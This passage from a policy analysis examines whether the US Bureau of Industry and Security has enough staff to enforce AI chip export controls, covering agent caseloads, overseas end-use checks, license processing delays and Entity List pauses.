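The count of 150 agents is the latest available, but the number may now be higher or lower. Congress funded 52 more enforcement positions in 2026 than in 2024, and Sheppard Mullin wrote in June 2026 that agents hired that fiscal year were already working on cases. But the Commerce Department as a whole has lost roughly a fifth of its staff, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July. She asked how many people had left BIS since January 2025. If BIS had also lost a fifth of its agents,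 the 2027 request would bring the total to 410, with 8.4 cases each. If BIS had filled all 52 new positions with agents and lost nobody, the total would be 492, with 7.0 cases each. Either way, the caseload per agent would reach the FBI's range if the number of cases stayed the same.

The total of 3,450 may also be too high. BIS's average of 23 cases is for field agents, but its 150 investigators may include supervisors and headquarters staff who carry few cases. Dunlap said most field offices had 10 to 12 agents. Nine offices of that size would have 90 to 108 agents, and BIS also has a few smaller offices and some agents posted to the FBI and other agencies. If 120 of the 150 investigators carried 23 cases each, the total would be 2,760. Two agents who share an investigation may also each count it, so the number of separate investigations could be lower still.

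### What cases per agent can and cannot measure

An agent who works 1,800 hours a year and spends all of them on 23 cases has 78 hours for each, or about two weeks. An agent with 10 cases has 180 hours for each, and one with 6 has 300. Two weeks may be enough to check a license that a company misread, but it is far too little to trace $2.5 billion of servers through several countries. If five agents spent a year on the server case alone, about 115 of their other cases would have to wait or go to colleagues.

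So the average is a poor measure of workload unless the cases are of similar size, and many must be nearly dormant. In fiscal 2024 BIS brought nearly 70 administrative actions, about one for every 50 open cases. Of those actions, 42 were orders denying export privileges to people whom courts had already convicted, which presumably took much less work than a new investigation. The count leaves out criminal charges and cases that ended in a warning, and agents also did other work, including detaining cargo more than 700 times. Even so, most of the 3,450 cases cannot have been close to a penalty. BIS could show how much caseload matters by publishing how long cases wait before an agent begins work and how many serious ones it closes for lack of time.

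Shared investigations also weaken the comparison with the FBI and HSI. Dunlap said many BIS agents might be managing 30 cases at once, though BIS did not lead all of them. An agent who supplies export records to an FBI-led investigation does less work than the FBI agent in charge, yet each may count one case. After June 2025, BIS ran less of the Megaspeed investigation, although its agents stayed involved. BIS's supporting role may therefore explain part of the gap between 23 cases and 6 to 10. Because the agencies share cases, more FBI agents could relieve BIS, though not its engineers. The FBI would still need BIS to determine whether a shipment required a license.

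New agents would also find new cases. Peters (2026) told a House subcommittee that more staff would produce more leads and proactive investigations. In 2025 the bureau had 19 leads waiting per agent, or about 2,850 in total. If a third of them became cases, 440 agents would have about 10 cases each instead of 7.8. That would be a good result if the new cases were serious, although the higher average caseload would make the hiring look less successful.

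Outreach to companies also takes up agents' time. Agents visit exporters to explain the rules and ask about odd orders, and some visits produce tips. Government training and outreach has slowed while penalties have risen, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. If agents have dropped visits to keep up with cases, the bureau may be finding fewer leads than it would with the same staff and a lighter caseload.

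### How much smuggling goes unseen

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to base a staffing level on. The estimate also predates the server indictment, which makes the low end hard to believe for 2025. If each chip, with its share of the server, costs $40,000, then 10,000 chips are worth $400 million, less than prosecutors say one group diverted in a few weeks of spring 2025.

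At the same price, 140,000 chips are worth $5.6 billion. The public cases account for perhaps a quarter of that, or about $1.4 billion. This total includes half of the $2.5 billion in server purchases, assuming the orders were spread evenly and half fell in 2024, plus all $160 million from Operation Gatekeeper. The estimate is generous, because prosecutors have put a figure on the diverted servers only for those few weeks. About $4.2 billion remains unexplained.

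The number of missing cases depends almost entirely on their size. Three or four schemes buying servers at the rate alleged in the Supermicro case would account for the $4.2 billion, as would 26 networks the size of Operation Gatekeeper or about 1,000 the size of Janford Realtor. Investigating a few huge schemes would need a small team with good access to manufacturers' sales records, while a thousand small ones would add nearly a third to the bureau's total caseload and need many more agents. The four charged cases include both large and small schemes, but they are a poor sample because large schemes leave more evidence and attract more attention.

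BIS may know of smuggling that the public has not heard about. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported on December 3 that investigators had turned to the FBI because Commerce Department leaders were obstructing their work. Dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). In November, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) had reported that former officials alleged failures to act on evidence of smuggling. A spokesperson for Lutnick called the December allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026).

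If the allegations are true, a shortage of agents did not cause those delays, because agents had already opened the cases and more agents would have produced more cases for the same officials to block. The public record doesn't settle whether the allegations are true. BIS did inspect Megaspeed in June 2025, and prosecutors announced three sets of chip charges between August and December of that year. But prosecutors could have brought those charges even if Commerce officials were holding up other cases, especially if investigators were taking their evidence to the FBI. BIS could help resolve the dispute by giving Congress the dates on which each chip investigation opened, stalled and moved to another agency.

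### Large penalties from a small force

Peters told the subcommittee that BIS had adapted to its limited staff by concentrating on enforcement "likely to maximize deterrence". The bureau's two largest recent settlements fit that approach. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, agreed to pay a $95 million civil penalty and forfeit $45 million over exports to companies on the Entity List. In February 2026 Applied Materials settled for $252 million over chipmaking equipment that went to a listed company.

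Sheppard Mullin counted over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026 and called it a record pace. Applied Materials accounts for about 98 percent of that sum. The remaining $6 million or so is close to what BIS imposed in civil penalties in all of fiscal 2024. Annual penalty totals are therefore a poor measure of how many violations BIS catches.

Both settlements concerned tools that could help China design or make its own AI chips, which may matter more in the long run than a shipment of servers. Neither involved smuggled chips. Large US companies are also easier to investigate than a trading firm abroad, because they keep records that investigators can subpoena and have money and reputations to protect. If BIS sends its best agents after such companies, it may deter other large exporters but do little about smugglers who set up a new firm for each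 scheme. The main deterrent for those smugglers is prison, which requires a criminal case and usually more investigators.

Peters also asked Congress for tougher penalties. The maximum civil penalty for dual-use export violations is now about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Applied Materials paid the maximum, which implies about $126 million in illegal sales. Peters compared this limit with the roughly $1.2 million per violation allowed under the rules for arms exports. But on his figures, the dual-use limit is already higher for any transaction above $600,000, so adopting the arms figure would mostly affect small sales. The seller of a large illegal shipment of AI servers already risks a penalty of twice its price, but BIS needs a free agent to build the case.

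## Checking chips abroad: overseas officers and end-use checks

BIS agents usually open a case after the goods have left the country. The bureau can sometimes catch or prevent a diversion earlier by sending someone to the foreign buyer's premises for an end-use check. Export control officers carry out most of these checks. They work from US embassies and consulates, and also brief companies on the rules and deal with foreign officials, according to an archived BIS page.

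In mid-2025 BIS had 12 officers in ten cities: Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. Several officers covered whole regions. None was based in Saudi Arabia, which is buying AI chips in bulk, or in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the November 2026 rule cites a high risk of diversion.

| Date | BIS enforcement staff abroad |
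|---|---|
| December 2020 | 7 officers |
| Fiscal 2022 and 2023 | 11 officers and 1 analyst |
| Mid-2025 | 12 officers |
| July 2026 | 25 enforcement officials |
| 2027 request | 65 enforcement officials |

The increase from 12 to 25 may be smaller than it looks. Kessler spoke of "enforcement officials", which could include analysts, and he gave the figure while describing budgeted positions, some of which may be vacant. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027* describes the 40 additional posts as export control officers.

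BIS completed 1,033 end-use checks in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023, according to GAO. In fiscal 2024 it completed over 1,440, in 60 countries. These totals cover all controlled goods, and BIS has published no figure for AI chips. About a third of the fiscal 2023 checks, 502, related mainly to Russia or Belarus, which left roughly 1,000 for everything else.

### How a check works

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure in five steps:

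1. An export compliance specialist searches shipping records, license files and intelligence for risky shipments or buyers, and proposes a check to a supervisor.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer arranges the visit with the embassy.
3. The officer visits the buyer, looks for the goods and collects evidence. The specialist will usually have asked the exporter for the license, invoice, shipping papers and product description beforehand.
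4. The specialist records the result and recommends a rating, which the supervisor confirms or changes.
5. If the result is bad, the specialist puts the company on an internal watch list and takes further action against it.

A favorable rating means the buyer is using the goods as the license and rules allow. An unfavorable rating means the officer found signs of a violation, such as goods that had gone elsewhere. The rating is unverified if the officer could not finish the check, for example, because the company refused entry or had no office at its address. BIS may then add the company to its public Unverified List, which tightens restrictions on sales to it.

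Two special agents based in the United States also travel to countries that no overseas officer covers. If the 12 officers had done all 1,440 end-use checks in 2024, each would have done 120. With 220 working days and no other duties, an officer would have had less than two days for each check, including travel and writing the report.

### Consent from the host government

US law gives BIS officers no right to enter buildings in other countries, so BIS depends on the buyer's cooperation and usually on the host government's. Singaporean police, for example, joined the Megaspeed inspection. China controls access much more tightly. Under a 2004 understanding with the United States, China's Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and its officials attend them.

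BIS has some leverage over a government that stalls. In October 2022 it announced that if a host government blocked a check on a company for 60 days, BIS would put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it would start moving the company to the Entity List. The threat works best on a company that still wants American goods and has little effect on a shell company that already has its chips.

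Consent to end-use checks matters more now that BIS may license some AI chips for China. The bureau's January 2026 guidelines make approval depend partly on the Chinese recipient screening its own customers and remote users, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). To verify that screening, an officer would need to see the recipient's customer files, with Chinese officials present.

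### What an officer can learn in a data center

An officer can confirm that a data center exists, has enough power and cooling for the servers on the invoice, and has servers in its racks. Matching serial numbers against the manufacturer's records shows whether they are the servers on the invoice. But the chips are inside the casing, so someone could have removed them from a server with the right label. To rule that out, the officer would have to open the machine or watch it run a diagnostic test.

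An officer can check a site by inspecting a random sample of its servers. If 2 percent of the servers were missing or empty, a sample of 150 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If 10 percent were, a sample of 29 would give about the same chance. At five minutes each, 150 servers would take 12.5 hours, or most of two working days. The officer has to choose the servers, because an operator with something to hide would pick intact ones.

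Even a thorough count shows only which chips were present on the day of the visit. The operator could ship the servers out the following week, or could have borrowed them for the inspection. The Supermicro defendants allegedly tried to mislead inspectors. Repeat visits reduce this risk, and chips that report their own location might reduce it further, but neither would show who is using the chips over a network.

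### What sampling achieves

Suppose 1,000 sites abroad hold controlled AI chips, and 2 percent of them, or 20, divert chips to forbidden buyers. If officers choose sites at random and every visit to a diverter exposes it, then:

*Chance of finding at least one diverter = 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ, where n is the number of checks*

Fifty checks give about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one diverter, and 150 give about 95 percent. On average, though, 50 checks would find only one of the 20.

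Good targeting can greatly reduce the number of checks needed to find diverters. Suppose analysts can identify 100 high-risk sites that include half of the diverters. Fifty checks within that group would find five diverters on average, while random selection would need 250 checks to find as many.

| 50 checks among 1,000 sites, 20 of them diverting | Chance of finding at least one | Average number found |
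|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 64% | 1 |
| From a high-risk group of 100 that includes 10 diverters | Over 99% | 5 |
| The same group, but advance notice lets half the diverters hide the problem | Over 90% | 2.5 |
| The same, and half the diverters also refuse entry | Just over 70% | 1.25 |

Refusals and advance notice together cancel most of the benefit of targeting. BIS can recover some of that benefit by treating a refusal as a warning and restricting further sales.

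BIS's recent practice falls well short of the targeted case. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 related to Russia and Belarus, and found that most of the specialists it interviewed did not know about or use the bureau's main targeting guidelines. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None carried out a risk assessment. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, in spreadsheets. They learned of some rule changes, including the October 2022 controls on AI chips, by email. The same office had found inconsistent selection methods in 2020.

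Follow-up was poor too. Fifteen of the companies from the 94 unverified checks never reached the internal watch list, and specialists added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. Only eight of the 94 checks led to a listing on the public Unverified List. In one case, a company did not respond to BIS and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it.

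BIS replied that almost 20 percent of the 676 Russia and Belarus checks had ended badly, which it took as evidence that the checks worked. But 94 of those 132 results were unverified, and only 38 checks, or 5.6 percent of the total, found signs of a violation. BIS also did not check a random sample, so there is nothing to compare these rates with. If a tenth of all checks were random, the bureau could learn how common diversion is and how much its targeting helps.

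The auditors also asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that an "arbitrary number" would push officers to rush. The concern about rushing is reasonable, but BIS could calculate the number from the rate of diversion it wants to be able to detect and how sure it wants to be of detecting it. Detecting a 2 percent rate with 95 percent confidence would take 149 random checks.

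### The work added by new sales and the November 2026 rule

Very large sales can be easier to inspect than small ones. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At 72 chips a rack, 70,000 chips would fill fewer than 1,000 racks, which could fit on a handful of campuses. A small team could visit each campus several times a year.

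Southeast Asia probably has more buyers, with smaller orders and many resellers among them. The November rule's new license requirements for five countries, four of them in this region, will give BIS more sites to visit. It will also have reports to read, because sellers must report the exempt sales to US-headquartered companies.

The rule's other main part, on data centers that serve Chinese companies, adds a different kind of work. BIS has not published the number of sites or operators involved, so any estimate depends on assumptions. The estimate below assumes that each person spends 150 days a year on this work and the rest on liaison, training and leave.

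| Added work each year | Low assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf campuses: two visits, 10 staff days each | 5 campuses, 100 days | 20 campuses, 400 days |
| Sites in the five newly covered countries: one visit, 5 staff days | 50 sites, 250 days | 300 sites, 1,500 days |
| Operators with Chinese customers: 20 staff days on records | 30 operators, 600 days | 150 operators, 3,000 days |
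| Total | 950 days, about 6 people | 4,900 days, about 33 people |

Meeting the high estimate would take most of the 40 posts BIS wants to add, leaving few for Russia, other goods or countries with no officer. In both columns, reading records takes more time than visiting buildings. Much of that reading could be done in Washington, so analysts who can trace company ownership may be more useful for it than officers abroad.

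### From counting servers to reading customer records

When a Chinese company rents computing power in Malaysia, no goods cross a border and every server stays where the license says it should be, so an officer who counts the machines will find nothing wrong. Evidence of the rental is in contracts, bills, login records and documents showing who owns the customer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centers and chip exporters to look into their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. A BIS reviewer would have to repeat some of that work. For a Singaporean customer, for example, the reviewer would have to find the ultimate parent company, which may sit behind several holding companies.

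The rule's threshold for computing power equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each. A large data center might have thousands of servers, and the ones a Chinese customer rents look like all the others. Morrison Foerster reads the threshold as applying to a single data center or a linked group, so a customer could apparently stay under it by renting a smaller amount from each of several unconnected operators. BIS would notice only if it compared the operators' customer lists.

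The reviewer also has to find out what the customer does with the chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. A Chinese retailer could rent chips for recommendations and use some of them to train a language model. BIS could not tell the difference from the bills, so it would need technical usage records and someone able to interpret them.

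These answers can change after the first review. An operator with no Chinese customers when it buys its chips needs a license if it later starts supplying Chinese customers above the threshold. Operators that were already supplying them above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. After that date, BIS has to look for those that never applied. It can start with earlier guidance, which, as Morrison Foerster noted, lists warning signs specific to data centers and companies that rent out computing power.

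BIS cannot easily force a foreign operator to hand over its records, but it can deny the operator future chips. It has also said it may impose new export or import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. A fast-growing data center company has good reason to cooperate, but a company that already has all the chips it needs has less reason to.

### Whether more officers are the best use of money

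Unless someone checks, BIS has only the buyer's word that a license condition is being met, and before 2026 it had about a dozen people abroad to do these checks worldwide. Unlike agents investigating past shipments, officers abroad can also stop a bad sale before the chips leave. A pre-license visit can reveal in an afternoon that a buyer has no data center. Failed checks also help investigators, as they did in the case against ALX Solutions.

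Checking chips abroad costs little compared with the value of the chips. The 2026 budget request put $19.5 million into overseas enforcement and would have brought the number of officers to 30, or about $650,000 per officer. This figure is rough because the budget line may cover other work or leave out some costs. If each officer made 15 thorough data center checks a year, each check would cost about $43,000. A site with 1,000 AI chips, at $40,000 each, holds $40 million in chips.

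The case against expansion starts with how few shipments officers check. The Inspector General's office found that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items and concluded that so few checks give no assurance of reducing the threat. BIS objected that most American exports, such as farm goods, are outside its jurisdiction or pose little risk. The objection is fair, and the 1 percent figure is weak evidence about AI chips.

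The sampling example gives a better reason for doubt. With 50 random checks among 1,000 sites, a diverter has a 5 percent chance of a visit. If half of the visits to diverters fail to expose them, the chance of getting caught is 2.5 percent. The penalty would then have to be more than 40 times the profit for diversion to lose money on average. A trading firm set up for one deal has little to lose, so these checks would hardly deter it. Even rare checks may deter a Gulf company that hopes to buy chips for another decade, because it could lose far more than the profit on one diverted shipment.

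Adding officers would also require more people in Washington to choose their targets. At 120 checks each, 65 officers could make 7,800 a year, more than five times the 2024 total. The specialists who already struggled to select and document about 1,500 could not keep up without better tools. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, written after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, predicted that fairly modest spending could make analysts five to ten times as productive. Even the low end of that forecast would match the gain from targeting in the example above.

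The first few new officers are easy to justify, especially in Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, where AI chips are going and BIS had no officers in mid-2025. The case for all 40 is weaker until BIS can choose its targets consistently and act on bad results. BIS told the auditors in March 2026 that work on automated targeting tools had begun but depended on funding.

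## Reviewing export licenses and keeping the rules current

Most end-use checks come too late to affect a licensing decision. BIS completed 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, but only 54 took place before the goods shipped, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. There was about one such pre-shipment check for every 565 license applications. For almost all the other applications, BIS staff had to judge the buyer from documents and intelligence.

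### What licensing officers and engineers decide

Suppose an exporter applies to send 2,000 advanced AI chips to a Thai company founded last year. The licensing officer has to find out who owns the company, whether it has a building with enough electricity, and who will use the chips. An engineer compares the chips' performance with the limits in the rules and considers whether the declared use makes sense. If the company says it needs all 2,000 chips to run a chatbot for a small hotel chain, an engineer who knows the field will see that the order is far too large, but a generalist may miss it.

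License applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China take more work to review. The officer also has to review the laboratory's test results and the buyer's screening of its own customers. To enforce the cap on exports to China, someone at BIS has to keep a running total across all the licenses.

Approval usually depends on conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips. Officials at the other departments told GAO that good conditions take a lot of effort to write and that BIS had removed some without consulting them. The Defense Department identified seven licenses where this had happened, which it discovered only when its staff looked up old cases as precedents. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of them, because the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the sale. Seven licenses are too few to show how common the problem is. More staff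 also would not have settled the disagreement between BIS and the Defense Department over a 2014 memo on standard wording.

A shortage of expertise is a more direct risk. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed 31 technology exporters. Some complained that BIS had too few people who understood semiconductors, and some also reported long waits before an officer started on their application.

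While an application waits, the chips stay with the seller, so slow licensing is not evidence that BIS is letting too many chips through. The delay may, however, lose the seller a customer to a foreign competitor. Chips may reach someone BIS meant to exclude if an officer misses a false buyer or leaves a condition off the license.

### Fewer applications, longer waits

| | 2013 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
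| Applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | About 30,500 |
| Funded posts in Export Administration | 217 | 218 (2024 figure) | 218 (assumed) |
| Applications per post | 114 | 174 | 140 |
| Average processing time | – | 38 days | 62 days |

The first two columns cover fiscal years, and the last covers a calendar year. Between 2013 and 2023, applications per post rose by about half. Other work shrank over the same period, which freed some staff time. For example, requests to classify goods fell from 5,577 to 3,700. BIS still took an average of 38 days to process an application in 2023, so the nearly fixed number of posts had not yet caused long delays.

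In 2025 BIS processed a fifth fewer applications than in 2023 but took 63 percent longer on each. This suggests that the number of staff positions was not the limit, since a lighter load should have shortened the wait.

However, the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, before the Trump administration took office. Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, left this out of a July letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Under Secretary Kessler. She compared 62 days with 38, which makes the current leadership look responsible for the whole increase.

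The 2024 increase may have come from a heavier load. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation, gives an estimate from two unnamed people that BIS processed roughly 25 percent fewer licenses in 2025 than in 2024. That would put the 2024 total at about 40,700, or 7 percent more than in 2023. Such a small increase can cause much longer waits if staff are already busy. In the simplest model of a queue:

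*Average time = time with no queue ÷ (1 − share of capacity in use)*

The table shows what the model predicts for 2024 and 2025 if BIS was using 85 percent of its capacity in 2023. The 2025 prediction uses a 15 percent fall in applications, a figure Bloomberg got from a person familiar with the bureau's operations.

| Assumption | Applications (2023 = 100) | Capacity (2023 = 100) | Average time |
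|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 100 | 38 days |
| 2024, with 7 percent more applications | 107 | 100 | 63 days |
| 2025, with 15 percent fewer than in 2024 | 91 | 100 | 25 days |
| 2025, with capacity also down 15 percent | 91 | 85 | 63 days |

The 85 percent is a guess, and the model leaves out the time that other departments take, so the results are only illustrative. They suggest that a fixed number of posts could explain the longer waits in 2024, but it cannot explain why the average wait stayed at about 60 days in 2025, when applications fell. For that to happen, BIS must have lost capacity, spent longer on each application or held some back.

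BIS blames some of the delay on the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, which took up almost 12 percent of the year. But licenses for chip sales to allies were already taking an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to data the Semiconductor Industry Association compiled from its members.

The official average also excludes applications BIS has not yet decided. If applications fell by 15 percent while the number processed fell by 25 percent, and BIS had kept up in 2024, about 4,000 more applications arrived in 2025 than BIS completed. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), an August survey of companies, describes applications pending for one to two years. When BIS decides these old cases, its average will rise, even if it is handling new ones faster.

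In the CSIS survey, 56 percent of responding companies reported average waits of more than 180 days, twice the legal limit. Industry groups distributed the survey, and companies with complaints had more reason to answer. Two-thirds of the respondents were semiconductor companies. Their waits could well be three times the official average for all goods, but responses from 31 companies that chose to take part are not enough to establish that.

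### The loss of experienced staff

BIS lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its workforce, between 2024 and April 2026, according to Office of Personnel Management figures that Bloomberg cited. BIS had 533 people at work at the end of fiscal 2024, so that loss would leave about 430. Warren's figure of roughly 20 percent is close, but it covers the whole Commerce Department and is weak evidence about BIS.

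Bloomberg's reporters used LinkedIn profiles, the bureau's website and interviews to trace departures from Export Administration, and found that nearly a fifth of the unit's 218 employees had left. Those who left included the director responsible for semiconductor licensing and at least 15 licensing officers. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior jobs had changed hands since the start of 2025. Nine of the senior officials who left had been at BIS for a decade or more.

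Departures on this scale could explain the lower output in 2025. If BIS replaced nobody, about 175 people processed 30,500 applications, or 174 each, which matches the load per post in 2023. The comparison is rough because some posts were vacant in 2023 and BIS has probably replaced some of the people it lost. Still, BIS can lose many staff while its number of funded posts stays constant. The departures cannot explain the 60-day average in 2024, because most of these people still worked there then.

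Experience also helps in ways an average does not capture, since an officer who has handled chip applications for ten years may recognize a buyer's address from an earlier case. Federal pay limits make such officers hard to replace, and most of the money for new staff in 2026 was for enforcement. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked, but even if that is true, BIS lost their knowledge.

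The losses may also affect the rules. In *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, the lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026) expect BIS to keep writing shorter, less technical rules that could cover many more transactions. Such rules take less expertise to write, but if they require licenses for harmless sales, the remaining officers will have more applications to read. Bloomberg also found that the office that worked with allies on export controls was completely vacant.

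### Review by the under secretary

Several people told Bloomberg that since 2025 Kessler has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. His predecessors rarely weighed in on individual applications. The regulations give the under secretary a defined role only in appeals, so a company appealing one of his vetoes would be appealing to the person who made it.

William Reinsch, who once ran BIS, argues in CSIS's *Management Matters* that this review is causing the growing backlog. With 250 working days in a year, 30,500 applications come to 122 a day, and reading each one for four minutes would take Kessler more than eight hours a day. If every application needs his approval, hiring more officers would only increase the number waiting for him.

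Kessler may not read every license. He has a computer system that speeds up the checks and lets him block any license, and he could let routine ones through unopened. Bloomberg's source familiar with the bureau agreed that the administration had taken more control but denied that this had caused a backlog. A close look at large chip sales is also justified, because a single license can send thousands of advanced chips abroad and Congress will hold the under secretary responsible if they end up in the wrong hands. That argument hardly justifies a close look at every license.

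Political review began before Kessler took office in March 2025. One of BIS's acting heads, who reportedly had little background in export controls, asked to review many licenses himself, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). Licensing officers also received orders to stop processing applications, and Bloomberg reported that this pause lasted for months. At a staff meeting in February 2026, Kessler reportedly said there was no pause, and some of the audience groaned. Bloomberg's source disputed that account.

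BIS could largely settle the dispute by publishing how long applications spend at each stage. Long waits before an officer opens the file would suggest a shortage of officers, while long waits after the officer and other departments have finished would suggest that the leadership is causing the delay. Companies in the CSIS survey reported both problems, so hiring would probably shorten some waits and leave others unchanged. Warren asked BIS to say by August 12 whether Kessler was reviewing applications himself and whether reduced staffing had caused the delays, but no reply appears to be public.

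### Whether BIS used to "rubber-stamp" licenses

The administration says its predecessors approved licenses too easily. Kessler told Congress that licenses "were being rubber-stamped", including some for sensitive technology and for companies on the Entity List. BIS says the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licenses for sales to listed companies, mostly the Chinese technology company Huawei and chipmaker SMIC. BIS granted 16 such licenses in the last nine months of 2025.

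The approval figures partly support this argument. According to Marine Link, BIS approved 85 percent of applications in fiscal 2023 and denied only 2 percent. It presumably returned most of the rest without a decision. But a low denial rate does not prove careless review, because companies seldom apply for licenses they expect BIS to refuse, and an officer can make a risky sale safer by adding conditions to the license.

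Stricter treatment of listed companies also explains little of the delay. The 2,100 licenses over four years average about 525 a year, or 1.4 percent of the applications BIS processed in 2023. They could raise the overall average substantially only if each took a very long time, and refusing nearly all of them as a matter of policy should make decisions quicker. Closer review of other applications may have added more time, but the average rose only from 60 days in the last year of the Biden administration to 62 in the first year of the Trump administration. Decisions were therefore already slow in 2024, even if BIS was approving licenses with little scrutiny then.

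### Licenses and listings delayed by trade talks

Several companies in the CSIS survey said their applications for sales to China were stuck at the final stage while BIS's leaders decided on a policy. The 20 companies that sold mainly to China had a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 days for seven others. China cases are often harder, and both groups are small. But 135 days is still well above the legal limit, so a hold on China licenses cannot explain all the delays.

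Policy had a clearer effect on the Entity List. Smugglers often change company names, so the list soon goes out of date unless BIS keeps updating it. BIS listed Tenco Technology Company in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons, then had to revise the entry in 2022 and 2024 because Tenco had changed its name. From 2018 to 2024, BIS added names every 35 days on average (Koren and Spicher, 2026, *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*).

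BIS added 465 entries to the Entity List in 2023 but only 142 in 2025. The last additions that year, on October 9, covered 26 entities and three addresses in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025)). Warren wrote on July 29, 2026 that there had been none since.

The administration paused the listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, not because BIS lacked staff. An interagency committee had already approved more than 100 companies for listing, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT, according to two people cited in Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*. Staff had already researched the companies, so BIS only had to publish the list. Some of the unlisted companies had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland, according to a source cited in Malay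 Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026).

The administration had reason to fear retaliation. At the end of September 2025, BIS issued the "affiliates rule", which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Days later, China began restricting American access to rare earth magnets and cited the rule as part of its justification. The rule covered an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone. At the 2023 rate, BIS would have needed 43 years to list that many one by one. A broad rule can therefore save a lot of staff time, although exporters then have to trace who owns their customers.

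BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year as part of the trade truce that followed. In November 2026, its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension until January 10, 2027. A government may reasonably decide that access to magnets matters more than a longer Entity List, and more staff at BIS would not change that decision.

BIS has resumed adding companies to the list. On November 23, 2026, it added Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under criminal investigation, and six related firms (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). If these were the first additions since October 2025, the pause lasted 410 days. At its earlier pace, BIS would have added names about 11 times in that period. The seven companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*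 (2026), although one is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek and CXMT are not among them, so the new listings do not show that the administration has stopped holding back listings of companies in China.

The Megaspeed listing was also late. BIS inspected the company in June 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to it the same month. Other suppliers could keep selling it goods that needed no license until the listing 17 months later. BIS cited the risk of diversion as its reason and did not say that any had taken place, so it apparently did not have to wait for proof.

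### What the 2027 request and the Senate bill would change

The 2027 budget request would do little for licensing. It includes $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts, but Kessler said they would support enforcement. Sheppard Mullin expects them to serve as expert witnesses in criminal cases and found no mention of the license backlog in the request. Forty new analysts would work on tariff investigations. The engineers might still help with licensing if they took over enforcement work from colleagues who also review licenses.

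Replacing the 15 licensing officers would cost $4.6 million a year if each cost as much as one of the engineers, about $308,000. That is about 2 percent of the $215 million increase the administration wants for BIS. New officers would need time to learn the work, and they could not speed up applications that were waiting for Kessler.

In June 2026 Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act. It would create technical advisory committees on export controls for chips, AI, robotics and other technologies, according to *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026). Members would sign nondisclosure agreements, and new members would replace them every three years. The Commerce Department would also have 120 days to review a 2025 BIS rule against AI chip smuggling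 and report to Congress.

The committees could give BIS some of the technical knowledge it has lost. Reinsch says BIS's experts depend on companies to learn about new technology, but the current leadership has told staff not to keep in touch with industry and has let the existing advisory committees become inactive. The leadership could leave new committees unused too. Bennet says the bill would increase BIS's funding but gives no amount. None of the provisions she lists would limit the under secretary's review of individual licenses.

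## Overseeing training runs: the machine-learning expertise needed

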